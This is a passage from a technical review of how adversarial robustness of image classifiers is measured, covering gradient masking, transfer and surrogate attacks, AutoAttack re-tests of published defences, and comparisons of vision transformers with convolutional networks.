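The reverse result, where the gradient-based attack wins, proves nothing. The gradients may be useful, or every attack may be failing and the gradient-based one failing least. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, compared attacks on a range of CIFAR-10 models. The manuscript still contains drafting notes, so its figures need some caution, but they show the problem well. The table gives accuracy at ε = 8/255:

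| Model | One step | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step training at 16/255 | 77.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient clipping during training | 54.0% | 11.5% | 41.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 73.0% | 39.0% |
| Feature Scatter | 71.5% | 67.5% | 67.0% | 39.0% |
| PGD training at 16/255 | 39.0% | 38.0% | 36.0% | 33.0% |

On the gradient-clipping model, PGD was stronger than SPSA by almost 30 points, so the rule did not flag the model, but AutoAttack then succeeded on every image. On Adversarial Interpolation, a published defence, SPSA was stronger than PGD by half a point. PGD scores move in steps of half a point and SPSA scores in steps of one point, which suggests that the attacks were tested on about 200 and 100 images. The difference between them was therefore too small to rely on, even though PGD overestimated the model's robust accuracy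 by at least 34 points.

Gomes judged that six of the models masked their gradients. SPSA beat the single-step attack on all six, but beat PGD on only two, each time by half a point. SPSA also beat the single-step attack by 43 points on an ordinary undefended network, where PGD reduced accuracy to zero. That gap correctly showed that one step was too weak, but it wasn't a sign of masked gradients. Comparing SPSA with another attack can therefore show that the other attack was too weak, but not why it failed or whether the model is robust.

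In the last row, SPSA beat PGD on a model that Gomes didn't consider masked. SPSA's win was still a valid warning about PGD, since AutoAttack's 33.0% confirms that PGD had missed some errors.

Gomes proposes a less computationally demanding test, which measures how closely the direction of a single step matches that of a full PGD run, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The average was 0.12 for gradient clipping, 0.45 for Adversarial Interpolation and 0.48 for Feature Scatter, compared with 0.65 to 0.77 for the other published defences. The test therefore singles out Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter, which the comparison with SPSA nearly missed. However, an undefended network scored 0.07, so a low value could mean either masked gradients or simply a lack of robustness.

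In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues built six automatic checks for failed attacks. They warn that a stronger attack may still lower a model's robustness score even when none of the checks finds a fault.

### Removing the suspect component

When someone adds a component to an existing classifier, the classifier without the component is an obvious surrogate. It shares almost everything with the target, and the attack doesn't need gradients through the new component. The attack also directly tests whether the component stops images that fool the bare classifier, as it is supposed to.

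*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) used this method, among others, to test nine defences that run an optimisation for every picture they classify. Some of these defences adjust the picture to "purify" it, and others the network's weights or internal values. The papers that introduced the nine defences had all overestimated their robustness. Four of the defences weakened an already robust classifier, and one took 518 times as long as its classifier alone.

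The anti-adversary defence slightly changes each image to make the classifier more confident in the label it has already chosen. This flattens the loss, which makes PGD and score-based search less effective, but it leaves the label unchanged apart from rare rounding effects. An image that fools the bare classifier therefore also fools the defended one. The defence was originally reported to have 79.2% accuracy under attack, but images transferred from the bare classifier reduced this to 63.7%, the same as for the classifier alone. Under RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted labels, accuracy was 66.6% with and without the defence.

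A test of SODEF, which adds a layer that solves a differential equation to a classifier, shows how a careless transfer test can go wrong. SODEF's designers transferred AutoAttack's images from the bare classifier, without the added layer. But AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails, and the bare classifier was robust, so most of the transferred images were unaltered. Croce and colleagues repeated the test with Auto-PGD and transferred the highest-loss version of each image, even if it hadn't fooled the bare classifier. SODEF's accuracy fell from 60.9% to 52.2%, slightly below the bare classifier's 53.9%. Pintor and colleagues found a related fault in four widely used attack libraries, whose versions of PGD return the last image even if an earlier one had fooled the model.

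The next table compares transfer from the bare classifier with the best attack on each defence. All figures are CIFAR-10 accuracies at ε = 8/255, except those in the last row, which use ε = 2/255.

| Defence, and what it does to each picture | Bare classifier | Defence under transfer | Defence under the best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-adversaries: raises confidence in the current label | 63.7% | 63.7% | 63.7% |
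| SODEF: passes it through a differential-equation layer | 53.9% | 52.2% | 52.2% |
| HD: moves it to raise the loss summed over all classes | 63.0% | 65.9% | 61.0% |
| Contrastive purification: moves it to lower a separately trained loss | 59.4% | 63.9% | 58.4% |
| AID-purifier: moves it until a detector rates it as unaltered | 49.3% | 56.0% | 43.8% |
| Self-supervised purification: moves it until altered copies get similar outputs | 0.0% | 51.0% | 3.7% |
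| Closed-loop control: corrects the network's internal values | 0.0% | 34.5% | 5.6% |

Transfer attacks came within six points of the best attack for the first four defences but fell 29 and 47 points short for the last two. They did worst where the bare classifier had no robustness of its own. AID-purifier fits this pattern on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, at ε = 12/255. Its bare classifier had only 10.5% accuracy, and the defence kept 62.0% accuracy under transfer but 29.1% under a direct attack. A fragile classifier fails under many different changes, so the attack may well produce one that purification easily undoes. Part of the 47-point gap arose because that transfer test used only a single step.

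Pintor and colleagues call this mistake a "non-adaptive attack", and their check for it counts images that fool the surrogate but not the target. A high count can indicate the mistake, but a component that really helped would also produce one. Only a stronger attack on the complete defence can distinguish the two cases.

The surrogate can also keep a simplified version of the component. HD normally takes 20 optimisation steps per image, so Croce and colleagues built adversarial images on a five-step version, using BPDA and averaging over its random starts, then tested them on the full defence. This lowered accuracy to 61.1%, compared with 65.9% for images built on the bare classifier. Counting an image as misclassified if either attack succeeded lowered accuracy only to 61.0%.

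### Training a surrogate on the defence's own answers

An attacker without the weights can train a surrogate to imitate the target. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, call this an adaptive black-box attack:

1. Take some of the training pictures and discard their labels.
2. Ask the defence to label them.
3. Train a new network on the pictures with the defence's labels.
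4. Run a gradient-based attack on the new network, and try the images on the defence.

"Adaptive" here means that the surrogate learns from the defence's labels, whereas an adaptive attack usually means one designed around how the defence works.

Mahmood and colleagues tested nine defences on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They measured each defence's gain, meaning its accuracy under attack minus that of an undefended network under the same kind of attack. On each data set, seven of the nine gained less than 25 points. The exceptions were BUZz and Odds on CIFAR-10, and BUZz and BaRT on Fashion-MNIST. The k-WTA defence, whose activation function has sudden jumps that mask its gradients, did about as well as no defence or slightly worse.

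The small gains reflect poorly on defences whose designers had tested them mainly with gradient-based attacks. But a gain is the difference between two upper bounds, and it depends on the surrogate's quality. When the attacker had only 1% of the training data, the attack also did less damage to the undefended network, so any defence had less room to improve on it. In that setting, one version of BUZz gained only 10.3 points on CIFAR-10.

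The large gains need even more caution. With the full training data and a momentum attack, BUZz gained up to 66.7 points on CIFAR-10 and Odds gained 31.9. Both defences can reject a picture as adversarial instead of labelling it, and a rejected picture gives the attacker no label to train on. Mahmood and colleagues point out that this may have produced a worse surrogate. Odds did well under transfer even though earlier researchers had exposed flaws in it by running PGD with a custom loss on the defence itself. BUZz's gain came with a 17-point drop in accuracy on unaltered pictures.

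### Giving every model an equally good surrogate

A poor surrogate can make a fragile network look robust. Undefended networks normally have almost no robust accuracy at ε = 16/255, yet the ten-step attack crafted on the ResNet-50 fooled the ViT on only 7.5% of pictures. The same attack fooled the ResNet-50 on 99.6% of pictures, so a high success rate on the surrogate does not mean the attack will work on the target.

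The same problem affects Serrano and colleagues' results for adversarial training. In a test they label "white box", training with PGD appeared to cut the attack success rate from 85.7% to 20.2%. But they built all the attack images on detectors without adversarial training, so this was a transfer test for the retrained detectors. Those detectors could be much weaker against images built on their own weights.

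The surrogate may also resemble one of the compared models more than the other, in which case the gap between their scores partly reflects that resemblance. A practical remedy is to test the images built on each model against all the others, as Tramèr and colleagues did with their five networks. The direct attacks have already produced these images, so each extra test takes only one forward pass per image. This requires saving each attack's highest-loss images, including those that failed on the model they were built on. If a model has an added component, the version without it should be included too.

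## Published defences re-tested with four attacks

Most published robustness scores come from the people who proposed the defence, and each group chooses its own attacks. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to remove that choice. It runs the same four attacks with the same settings on every model, so scores don't depend on how well each group tuned its attacks. In 2020 they used it to re-test models from recent conference papers. The best CIFAR-10 model they tested at ε = 8/255 kept 59.53% accuracy, and a 2024 model by Bartoldson and colleagues has since reached 74%. The 2020 results are still useful because they list each attack's score separately. AutoAttack is also still in use, for example in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026).

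### The four attacks and their budgets

The table gives the most work AutoAttack does on one image.

| Attack | Runs | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, untargeted | 1 | 100 iterations |
| Auto-PGD with DLR, targeted | 9, one per wrong class | 900 iterations |
| FAB, targeted | 9, one per wrong class | 900 iterations |
| Square Attack | 1 | 5,000 queries |

Each iteration of Auto-PGD takes one forward and one backward pass, so its ten runs need about 2,000 passes. Only images that survive every attack need the full computation, so fragile models are quick to test. The user chooses only the norm and ε.

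AutoAttack has no transfer-based attack. Adding one would mean choosing a surrogate for every model, and AutoAttack is meant to run without settings. The omission probably matters little for ordinary classifiers. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%. The omission matters more for a classifier with an added component, where adversarial images built on the classifier without that component can be among the best available.

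### Thirteen large overestimates

Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models, which always give the same answer to the same picture. The set included 43 models trained against ℓ∞ changes and six trained against ℓ2 changes. For 48 of the 49, worst-case accuracy over the four attacks was lower than the published figure. It was 0.03 points higher for the remaining model, whose designers had tested it with a version of PGD using 180 restarts.

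The median drop was just under four points. But thirteen models lost more than 10 points, and eight of those lost more than 30. One MNIST model fell from a published 64.25% to zero. Some of the small drops may be partly due to chance, because some papers tested only part of the test set. Croce and Hein had to retrain three models from the designers' code, including the MNIST model that fell to zero. Several research groups supplied neither a model nor code.

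The re-test changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. By published figures, a model by Zhang and Xu ranked first among the 25 CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255, and the one from Mądry's group ranked 17th. Under AutoAttack, the model from Mądry's group ranked 10th and Zhang and Xu's ranked 17th.

On four of the 13 models with large drops, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy caused nearly all of the drop by itself, so the problem with the original tests was mainly badly run attacks rather than a lack of variety. One of the four is an ensemble of three networks that Pang and colleagues trained in 2019 to differ in their predictions for the incorrect classes. They had reported results for PGD and two closely related attacks, each with ten steps of ε/10. With steps that small, a colour value can move from its original to the edge of its allowed range only if all ten steps go in the same direction.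 *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes a re-test at ε = 0.01 in which tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%. Using 250 steps lowered it to 10%, and repeated runs combined with a different kind of attack lowered it to zero.

On seven of the 13, by contrast, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy gave a score higher than the published one or within a point of it. Changing the loss helped on these seven models, although improving the step schedule had not. Targeted DLR lowered the published score of all 13 models by more than 10 points, but it missed too many errors on the model by Xiao and colleagues to be relied on alone.

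### Each attack fails on some model

Three of the re-tested defences show how differently the four attacks can behave. The model by Pang and colleagues that left PGD without a gradient comes from *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which proposes training a network to place each picture's internal features near a preset centre for its class. *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (2019), by Chan and colleagues, proposes training a network so that its gradient with respect to the picture looks like a picture. In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2019), Xiao and colleagues change the network's activation function so that only the k largest values in each layer pass through and the rest become zero.

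| CIFAR-10 accuracy | Pang | Chan | Xiao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 93.52% | 93.79% | 79.28% |
| Published, under attack | 31.4% | 15.5% | 52.4% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 89.48% | 2.06% | 39.99% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 0.00% | 0.53% | 32.34% |
| FAB | 0.00% | 58.13% | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 35.82% | 71.43% | 20.44% |
| Worst case over all four | 0.00% | 0.26% | 18.50% |

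*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* reports that the Pang model's logit is typically near 0 for the chosen class and near −200 for the others. This gap makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish. Square Attack found many errors but failed on more than a third of the images.

The results are almost reversed on the Chan model, where the attack that failed on the Pang model works well but FAB and Square Attack miss most of the errors. Someone who ran only those two would conclude that the published 15.5% was much too low. FAB may fail because a gradient trained to look like a picture is a poor guide to how far away the decision boundary is, though Croce and Hein didn't test this.

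With Xiao's activation function, a tiny change to the picture can alter which values are among the k largest, which makes the output jump. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* plots the margin along a random direction and shows several such jumps within a change of 0.1%. Between jumps the margin is nearly flat, so the gradient gives little guidance. Square Attack, which searches without using gradients, did best. The designers had relied on transfer attacks for their gradient-free test and had left out search-based ones.

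Even 18.50% was too high for this model, since *RobustBench* reports 7.40% after 30 restarts of Square Attack instead of one. Its maintainers therefore added a warning to AutoAttack that appears when Square Attack lowers the score by over 0.2 points more than the gradient-based attacks did.

In Croce and Hein's additional results, Square Attack left the 2019 ensemble with 88.55% accuracy at ε = 0.02, while Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left it with 0.18%. This gap of about 88 points is larger than the 70 points they give as Square Attack's largest shortfall.

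### A ranking that two kinds of attack get wrong

On these three models the attacks disagree so sharply that anyone who ran two or three of them would notice. Agreement is more dangerous. Zhang and Xu's defence is Adversarial Interpolation, the one on which Gomes found PGD and SPSA half a point apart. Here it is beside the model from Mądry's group:

| Attack | Zhang and Xu | Mądry's group | Zhang and Xu's lead |
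|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 71.40% | 44.75% | +26.65 |
| Square Attack | 66.88% | 53.10% | +13.78 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 37.54% | 44.28% | −6.74 |
| FAB | 38.99% | 44.75% | −5.76 |
| Worst case over all four | 36.45% | 44.04% | −7.59 |

Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and Square Attack both wrongly rank Zhang and Xu's model first by a wide margin. Their agreement looks like independent confirmation because Auto-PGD follows the gradient and Square Attack doesn't use it. Square Attack lowers the accuracy of Zhang and Xu's model 4.5 points further than Auto-PGD does, which is the usual warning sign. But taking the lower of the two figures for each model would still put Zhang and Xu's 22 points ahead.

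Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation in *Imbalanced Gradients*. An attack can raise the margin loss by lowering the correct class's logit or by raising a rival's. If these require moving the input in opposite directions, the attack follows the steeper slope, even if that never causes a misclassification. In their one-dimensional example, moving right lowers the correct class's logit quickly at first, so the attack goes right, but the rival's logit never overtakes it. Moving left would raise both logits, and the rival's would end up higher. The gradient points in the wrong direction even though it is neither zero nor noisy.

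They checked this by running PGD on only half of the loss, the part that raises the logit of the highest-scoring wrong class. This weakened the attack on an ordinary adversarially trained model, as one would expect from discarding information, but strengthened it on Zhang and Xu's model and three others.

Ma and colleagues suspected label smoothing, a training method that replaces the target "100% frog" with a smaller share for frog and equal shares for the other classes. Zhang and Xu's defence uses it. They trained the same wide residual network with and without it, and attacked both versions with PGD and with their own attack, which first works on the two halves of the margin separately:

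| Training | PGD | Ma and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, label smoothing | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Adversarial, label smoothing | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Label smoothing raised the adversarially trained model's PGD score by nearly six points, which would be enough to publish a new defence, but it did not raise the model's score under the stronger attack.

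The effect is better established than its explanation. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) agrees that label smoothing gives no real robustness but disputes that imbalanced gradients fully account for this, and does not settle on another cause. Ma and colleagues' measure of imbalance also predicts robustness poorly, since one defence with a higher imbalance than Chan's was 34 points more robust. Neither paper explains Square Attack's result. The attack accepts a change only if the margin improves, so the same misleading slope may have hindered it.

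Whatever the cause, attacking one wrong class at a time isn't enough to fix the problem. Targeted runs with the plain margin loss and a small fixed step left Zhang and Xu's model with 66.30% accuracy in Ma and colleagues' tests, while targeted DLR with Auto-PGD left it with 37.53%. Step size probably explains some of the difference. When Croce and Hein tested fixed-step PGD with cross-entropy, increasing the step size from ε/4 to 2ε lowered this model's accuracy from 71.42% to 62.52%.

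### MNIST, where search usually does best

On CIFAR-10, Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks only on Xiao's model. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, it left the lowest accuracy on eight of nine models, 0.6 to 5.6 points below the best gradient-based attack, and tied at zero on the ninth. More restarts of the gradient-based attacks narrow this gap but do not close it. On the MNIST model from Mądry's group, one run of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 90.57% accuracy and five runs left 89.40%, while a single run of Square Attack left 88.56%.

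The choice of attack can also change a ranking. Under the three gradient-based attacks, an MNIST model by Jang and colleagues scores 3.5, 3.0 and 1.1 points higher than Mądry's. Under Square Attack, and in the worst case across all four attacks, Mądry's scores about half a point higher. That gap is too small to rank the two models on 10,000 images, but it means Jang's apparent lead doesn't hold up. Square Attack, which uses search instead of gradients, gave an accurate result here but a misleading one for Zhang and Xu's model, so always trusting the gradient-free attack would fail for that model.

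### What the other attacks add on ordinary models

For well-behaved adversarially trained models, one attack can find almost all the failures that the four find together. On the CIFAR-10 model by Carmon and colleagues, targeted DLR alone lowered accuracy to 59.54%. The other three attacks broke only one more of the 10,000 images, which lowered it to 59.53%.

That result is typical. Sixteen of the 25 CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255 scored less than 10 points below their published results. For these 16, combining attacks brought a median gain of 0.02 points, or two images. It brought no gain, at the precision reported, on the six models trained against ℓ2 changes.

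The six models on which using diverse attacks gained more than 0.30 points all scored more than 20 points below their published results, and five of them come from defences in which Ma and colleagues found imbalanced gradients. So using diverse attacks helps mostly when something is wrong with the model or with an attack on it.

Later attacks give little sign that the four attacks agree on ordinary models only because they miss the same adversarial examples. Another targeted attack lowered the scores of the top three CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench in 2021 by at most 0.06 points. Ma and colleagues replaced two of AutoAttack's four attacks with their own. The scores changed by at most 0.05 points on the 11 models they considered free of imbalanced gradients, and by up to 0.40 on the other six. An undiscovered kind of attack could still do better, but several groups have looked for stronger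 attacks and fooled the models on only a few more images in 10,000.

The extra attacks are worth running even on models trained by a familiar method. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey of robustness testing, cites work in which TRADES, one of the best-established forms of adversarial training, masked gradients under certain batch sizes, learning rates and loss weights. Knowing the training method is therefore not enough to tell whether a particular model masks gradients, but the other attacks can help show whether it does.

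### Different training on the same architecture

These failures are not yet evidence about architecture. Seven of the 25 models, including Carmon's and Zhang and Xu's, use WideResNet-28-10, a convolutional network, and their scores under AutoAttack range from 26.93% to 59.53%. Another seven use the deeper WideResNet-34-10, with scores from 0.26% for Chan's model to 49.12%. The models in each group differ in their training and sometimes in their training data. Scores vary so widely within each group that an average per architecture would mostly reflect which defences happened to use it.

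Ma and colleagues' comparison is better controlled, because only the labels changed, not the network. The failure of Xiao's defence comes closest to an architectural one, since an activation function is part of the network's design. But its designers chose that function to disrupt the gradient, so the failure is weak evidence about the DenseNet-121 they put it in. Croce and Hein also note that larger models weren't necessarily more robust, though the larger and smaller networks were trained differently. All the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models in their study were convolutional, so it can't show whether the same four attacks would be equally effective on a vision transformer.

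## Convolutional networks and vision transformers under the same attacks

A vision transformer processes images differently from a convolutional network, so an attack that works well on convolutional networks might miss more of the transformer's errors. The transformer would then look more robust than it is, and a comparison based on that attack would be wrong.

### How each kind of network processes an image

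The first layer of a convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in the picture, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge does so wherever the edge appears. Each value in the layer's output depends only on a small neighbourhood of pixels. The next layer filters that output in the same way, so its values depend on slightly larger areas. After many layers, a value can depend on the whole picture.

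A vision transformer (ViT) first cuts the picture into square patches. A 224 × 224 ImageNet picture gives 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, and the network converts the 768 colour values in each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Each layer then updates the tokens through attention. For each token, it computes one weight for every token in the picture, with the weights adding up to 1, and averages the tokens' contents using these weights. The weights depend on the picture, and one corner can affect the opposite corner in the first layer. MLP-Mixer, a third design, also uses patches but replaces attention with ordinary fully connected layers, whose weights are the same for every picture.

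These differences could affect how well attacks work. Square Attack changes square blocks of pixels, which suit convolutional filters but may suit a transformer's patches less well. Attention computes its weights with softmax, the same function that turns logits into probabilities, so its gradient could shrink when one token gets nearly all the weight. An adversarial image built on a convolutional surrogate may exploit patterns that a transformer doesn't use. But gradient-based attacks run on a standard transformer without modification, because every step in it has a derivative.

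Some attacks designed for transformers change the values in one or a few patches without limit and leave the rest of the picture alone. A single patch holds 0.5% of the values in an ImageNet picture. If each value can move from 0 to 1, changing one patch can produce an ℓ∞ size of 1, about 64 times the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255, and an ℓ2 size of 27.7, about nine times the usual limit of 3. Patch attacks therefore use a different threat model, and a transformer that fails under them may still have higher robust accuracy than a convolutional network under an ℓ∞ limit.

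### A ranking that came from the attack

Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, ran six attacks on transformers and convolutional networks without adversarial training. The convolutional networks included ordinary ResNets and Big Transfer models (BiT), which learn from a large image collection before fine-tuning on the target data. The table gives the share of 1,000 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images that survived at ε = 0.031:

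| Model | One step | BPDA | PGD with momentum | PGD | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-M-R101x3, convolutional | 85.2% | 17.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| BiT-M-R50x1, convolutional | 66.0% | 14.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT-L-16, transformer | 56.3% | 28.7% | 5.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B-32, transformer | 37.9% | 17.6% | 4.4% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-56, convolutional | 23.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

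Under the single-step attack, the larger BiT model leads ViT-L-16 by 29 points, and ViT-L-16 leads ResNet-56 by 33. Under BPDA, ViT-L-16 ranks first. Auto-PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack reduce every model's accuracy to zero, so these leads come entirely from overestimating robustness. The single-step ranking also doesn't divide by architecture, since convolutional networks come both first and last.

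The ImageNet results at ε = 0.062 are similar. Under a one-step attack, the largest BiT model still classified 60.9% of images correctly, compared with at most 29.8% for the transformers and 11.8% for ResNet-50. Under PGD or Auto-PGD, none of these models classified any images correctly.

Mahmood and colleagues included BPDA to check whether the attention layers, or anything else in the transformers, masked the gradient. Auto-PGD gives better evidence that nothing did, because it used the transformers' own gradients and caused an error on every image. PGD and its momentum version left a few images correctly classified by the CIFAR-10 transformers and none by the convolutional networks. This is weak evidence that fixed-step attacks work slightly less well on transformers, though the PGD results on ImageNet don't show the same difference.

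### Smaller changes to undefended models

When every model has a robust accuracy of zero, a smaller ε is needed to tell them apart. Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, tested ε values from 0.1/255 to 3/255 on ImageNet-style pictures. They reported attack success rates, which are converted to accuracy in the table. "Extra data" means that the model was trained on another large image collection before ImageNet.

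| Model | No attack | PGD, 0.1/255 | PGD, 0.3/255 | PGD, 3/255 | One step, 3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16, extra data | 89.3% | 77.2% | 39.9% | 0.0% | 32.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.6% | 70.8% | 31.7% | 0.5% | 9.0% |
| Mixer-L/16 | 80.0% | 58.9% | 32.7% | 0.6% | 32.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.0% | 64.2% | 13.7% | 0.0% | 6.1% |
| ResNet-50, extra data | 96.3% | 60.6% | 9.8% | 0.6% | 12.5% |

At a limit of 0.3/255, each transformer and mixer was more accurate than each convolutional network on more than 945 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. But an ordinary image file stores colour in whole steps, so it can't hold a change of 0.3/255. At 1/255, the smallest change it can hold, PGD left every model in the study with less than 8% accuracy. The advantage holds under the threat model as defined, but it would matter little to someone who receives pictures as ordinary files.

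At a perturbation size of 0.1/255, Mixer-L is less accurate than ResNet-50. Benz and colleagues describe this as a reversal at very small perturbations. Most of the reversal comes from errors the models make without any attack, since Mixer-L's accuracy on unaltered images is 13 points lower. The attack lowered Mixer-L's accuracy by 21 points and ResNet-50's by 29.

The last column shows the same problem as the CIFAR-10 results. A single-step attack at 3/255 left the largest transformer and the mixer with about 33% accuracy and ResNet-50 with 6%, but PGD reduced all three to almost zero. Someone using only the single-step attack would have reported a 27-point lead for the newer designs.

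### Measuring the distance to an error

Benz and colleagues also ran attacks that look for the smallest change to an image that causes an error. The Carlini–Wagner attack and DeepFool use the model's gradients, while the Boundary Attack uses only its predicted labels. The table gives the ℓ2 size of the changes these attacks found. Larger values suggest a more robust model, but each is only an upper bound on the smallest change that would cause an error.

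| Model | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool | Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16, extra data | 0.459 | 0.548 | 7.408 |
| ViT-B/16, extra data | 0.468 | 0.425 | 3.980 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.408 | 0.308 | not reported |
| ViT-L/16 | 0.335 | 0.261 | not reported |
| Mixer-L/16 | 0.297 | 0.377 | 1.951 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.371 | 0.287 | 1.740 |
| ResNet-50, extra data | 0.380 | 0.149 | 1.846 |

ResNet-50 ranks above Mixer-L under the Carlini–Wagner attack but below it under DeepFool. For each model, the lower of the two figures is the better estimate. Among the four models trained on ImageNet alone, this estimate ranges from 0.261 to 0.308, with ResNet-50 in the middle at 0.287. With extra training data, it is higher for both transformers and much lower for ResNet-50. Most of the transformers' apparent advantage under an ℓ2 limit may therefore come from their training data.

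The Boundary Attack exaggerates the differences between models. It needed a change 4.3 times as large to fool the ViT-L/16 trained with extra data as to fool ResNet-50, while the ratio was 1.6 in the better of the two gradient-based results. The Boundary Attack ran on only 100 pictures, but sampling error is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The attack seems to have searched less effectively on the transformer, and that kind of failure could make a comparison between architectures misleading.

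A second query-based attack, Bandits, failed most often on a different model, Mixer-B. Bandits estimates a gradient from the model's outputs, and Benz and colleagues allowed it 10,000 queries and an ℓ2 change of 5. It succeeded on 94% of pictures for ResNet-50, 91% for ViT-B, 87% for Mixer-L and 41% for Mixer-B. They count the lower success rates and higher query numbers for the transformers and mixers as evidence of robustness. But the gradient-based attacks needed changes of less than 0.55 on average, so almost no model should have any robust accuracy when changes of up to 5 are allowed. Bandits therefore missed adversarial examples that exist for most of the 59% of pictures on which it failed against Mixer-B. Architecture doesn't explain the failure, because Mixer-L has the same design and Bandits usually succeeded against it.

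To explore why convolutional networks might be easier to fool, Benz and colleagues trained three small networks of about the same size on a toy problem with one picture per class, a vertical or a horizontal black stripe on grey. The change that fooled the convolutional network repeated stripes across the whole picture, because its filters respond to a stripe anywhere. The change that fooled the fully connected network had a stripe mainly in the centre, and the transformer's consisted of square patches. The Carlini–Wagner attack needed a change of 12.6 to fool the convolutional network, 25.1 for the fully connected one and 27.8 for the transformer.

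The explanation is plausible because a filter that responds everywhere gives an attacker more places to add evidence for the wrong class. But the paper itself calls the link vague, and two training pictures can't establish much. Even in this comparison, the measured distance depends on the attack. A second attack, DDN, found almost the same distance as Carlini–Wagner for the fully connected network but gave 60.0 for the transformer, more than twice the Carlini–Wagner figure.

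### Transfer between architectures

Mahmood and colleagues also made adversarial images on each CIFAR-10 model (the source) and tested them on the others (the targets), starting only from pictures that both models classified correctly. For each pair, they kept the most successful of three attacks. The table gives the share of images that fooled the target. Where the source and target have the same name, the source is a separately trained copy.

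| Images built on | ViT-L-16 | BiT-M-R50x1 | ResNet-56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L-16 | 89.6% | 42.5% | 13.0% |
| BiT-M-R50x1 | 5.7% | 100.0% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-56 | 5.3% | 22.5% | 85.9% |

Adversarial images built on ViT-L-16 fooled BiT-M-R50x1 42.5% of the time, but those built on BiT-M-R50x1 fooled ViT-L-16 only 5.7% of the time. The two rates were 47.6% and 15.5% on CIFAR-100, and 34.3% and 11.8% on ImageNet. Benz and colleagues also found that attacks transferred more often from ViT-B/16 to ResNet-50 (31.7%) than from ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16 (17.7%).

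A direct attack reduces both models' accuracy to zero, so the asymmetry doesn't show which is more robust. But a test that used only BiT-M-R50x1 as the surrogate would put ViT-L-16's accuracy at about 94% instead of zero.

Adversarial examples can transfer better from a transformer to a convolutional network than between two convolutional networks. ViT-L-16 was a better surrogate for the BiT model than ResNet-56 was, although ResNet-56 and BiT are both convolutional. This may be partly because the ViT and BiT models share large-scale pre-training. ViT-L-16 was also a better surrogate for ResNet-56 than the BiT model was. On ImageNet, adversarial examples transferred between two BiT models of different sizes only 25% to 28% of the time, compared with more than 86% in both directions between ResNet-50 and ResNet-152. One surrogate per family may therefore not be enough.

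### Attacking a mixed ensemble

Because few adversarial images transfer between transformers and convolutional networks, a defence could keep one of each and pick between them at random for each picture. Mahmood and colleagues considered such a pair on ImageNet, a ViT-L-16 and the largest BiT model. A momentum attack on the transformer fooled it every time, but the same images fooled the BiT model only 26.3% of the time. The average success rate is about 63%, so the pair appears to have 37% robust accuracy even though neither model has any.

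This reasoning assumes that the attacker works on one model at a time. Their Self-Attention Gradient Attack (SAGA) uses both gradients at each step:

$$x^{t+1} = x^{t} + \alpha\ \mathrm{sign}\left(a_C\,\nabla_x L_C + a_V\,\varphi \odot \nabla_x L_V\right)$$

Here L_C and L_V are the losses of the convolutional network and the transformer, and a_C and a_V are weights that the attacker chooses. The map φ has one number for every colour value in the picture, and ⊙ means value-by-value multiplication. To compute φ, the attack combines the attention weights from all the transformer's layers into a measure of how strongly each patch affects the output, then multiplies this by the picture.

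The numbers in φ are never negative, so they can't reverse the transformer's gradient. They matter where the transformer's and the convolutional network's gradients have opposite signs. There, the attack tends to follow the transformer's gradient in regions where the transformer's attention is highest, and the convolutional network's gradient elsewhere.

SAGA succeeded 74.0% of the time on CIFAR-10, 84.4% on CIFAR-100 and 91.8% on ImageNet, and beat both a plain sum of the gradients and the best single-model attack. The ensemble's apparent robust accuracy on ImageNet fell from 37% to about 8%. The remaining 26% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is an upper bound, because it comes from one attack with hand-picked weights.

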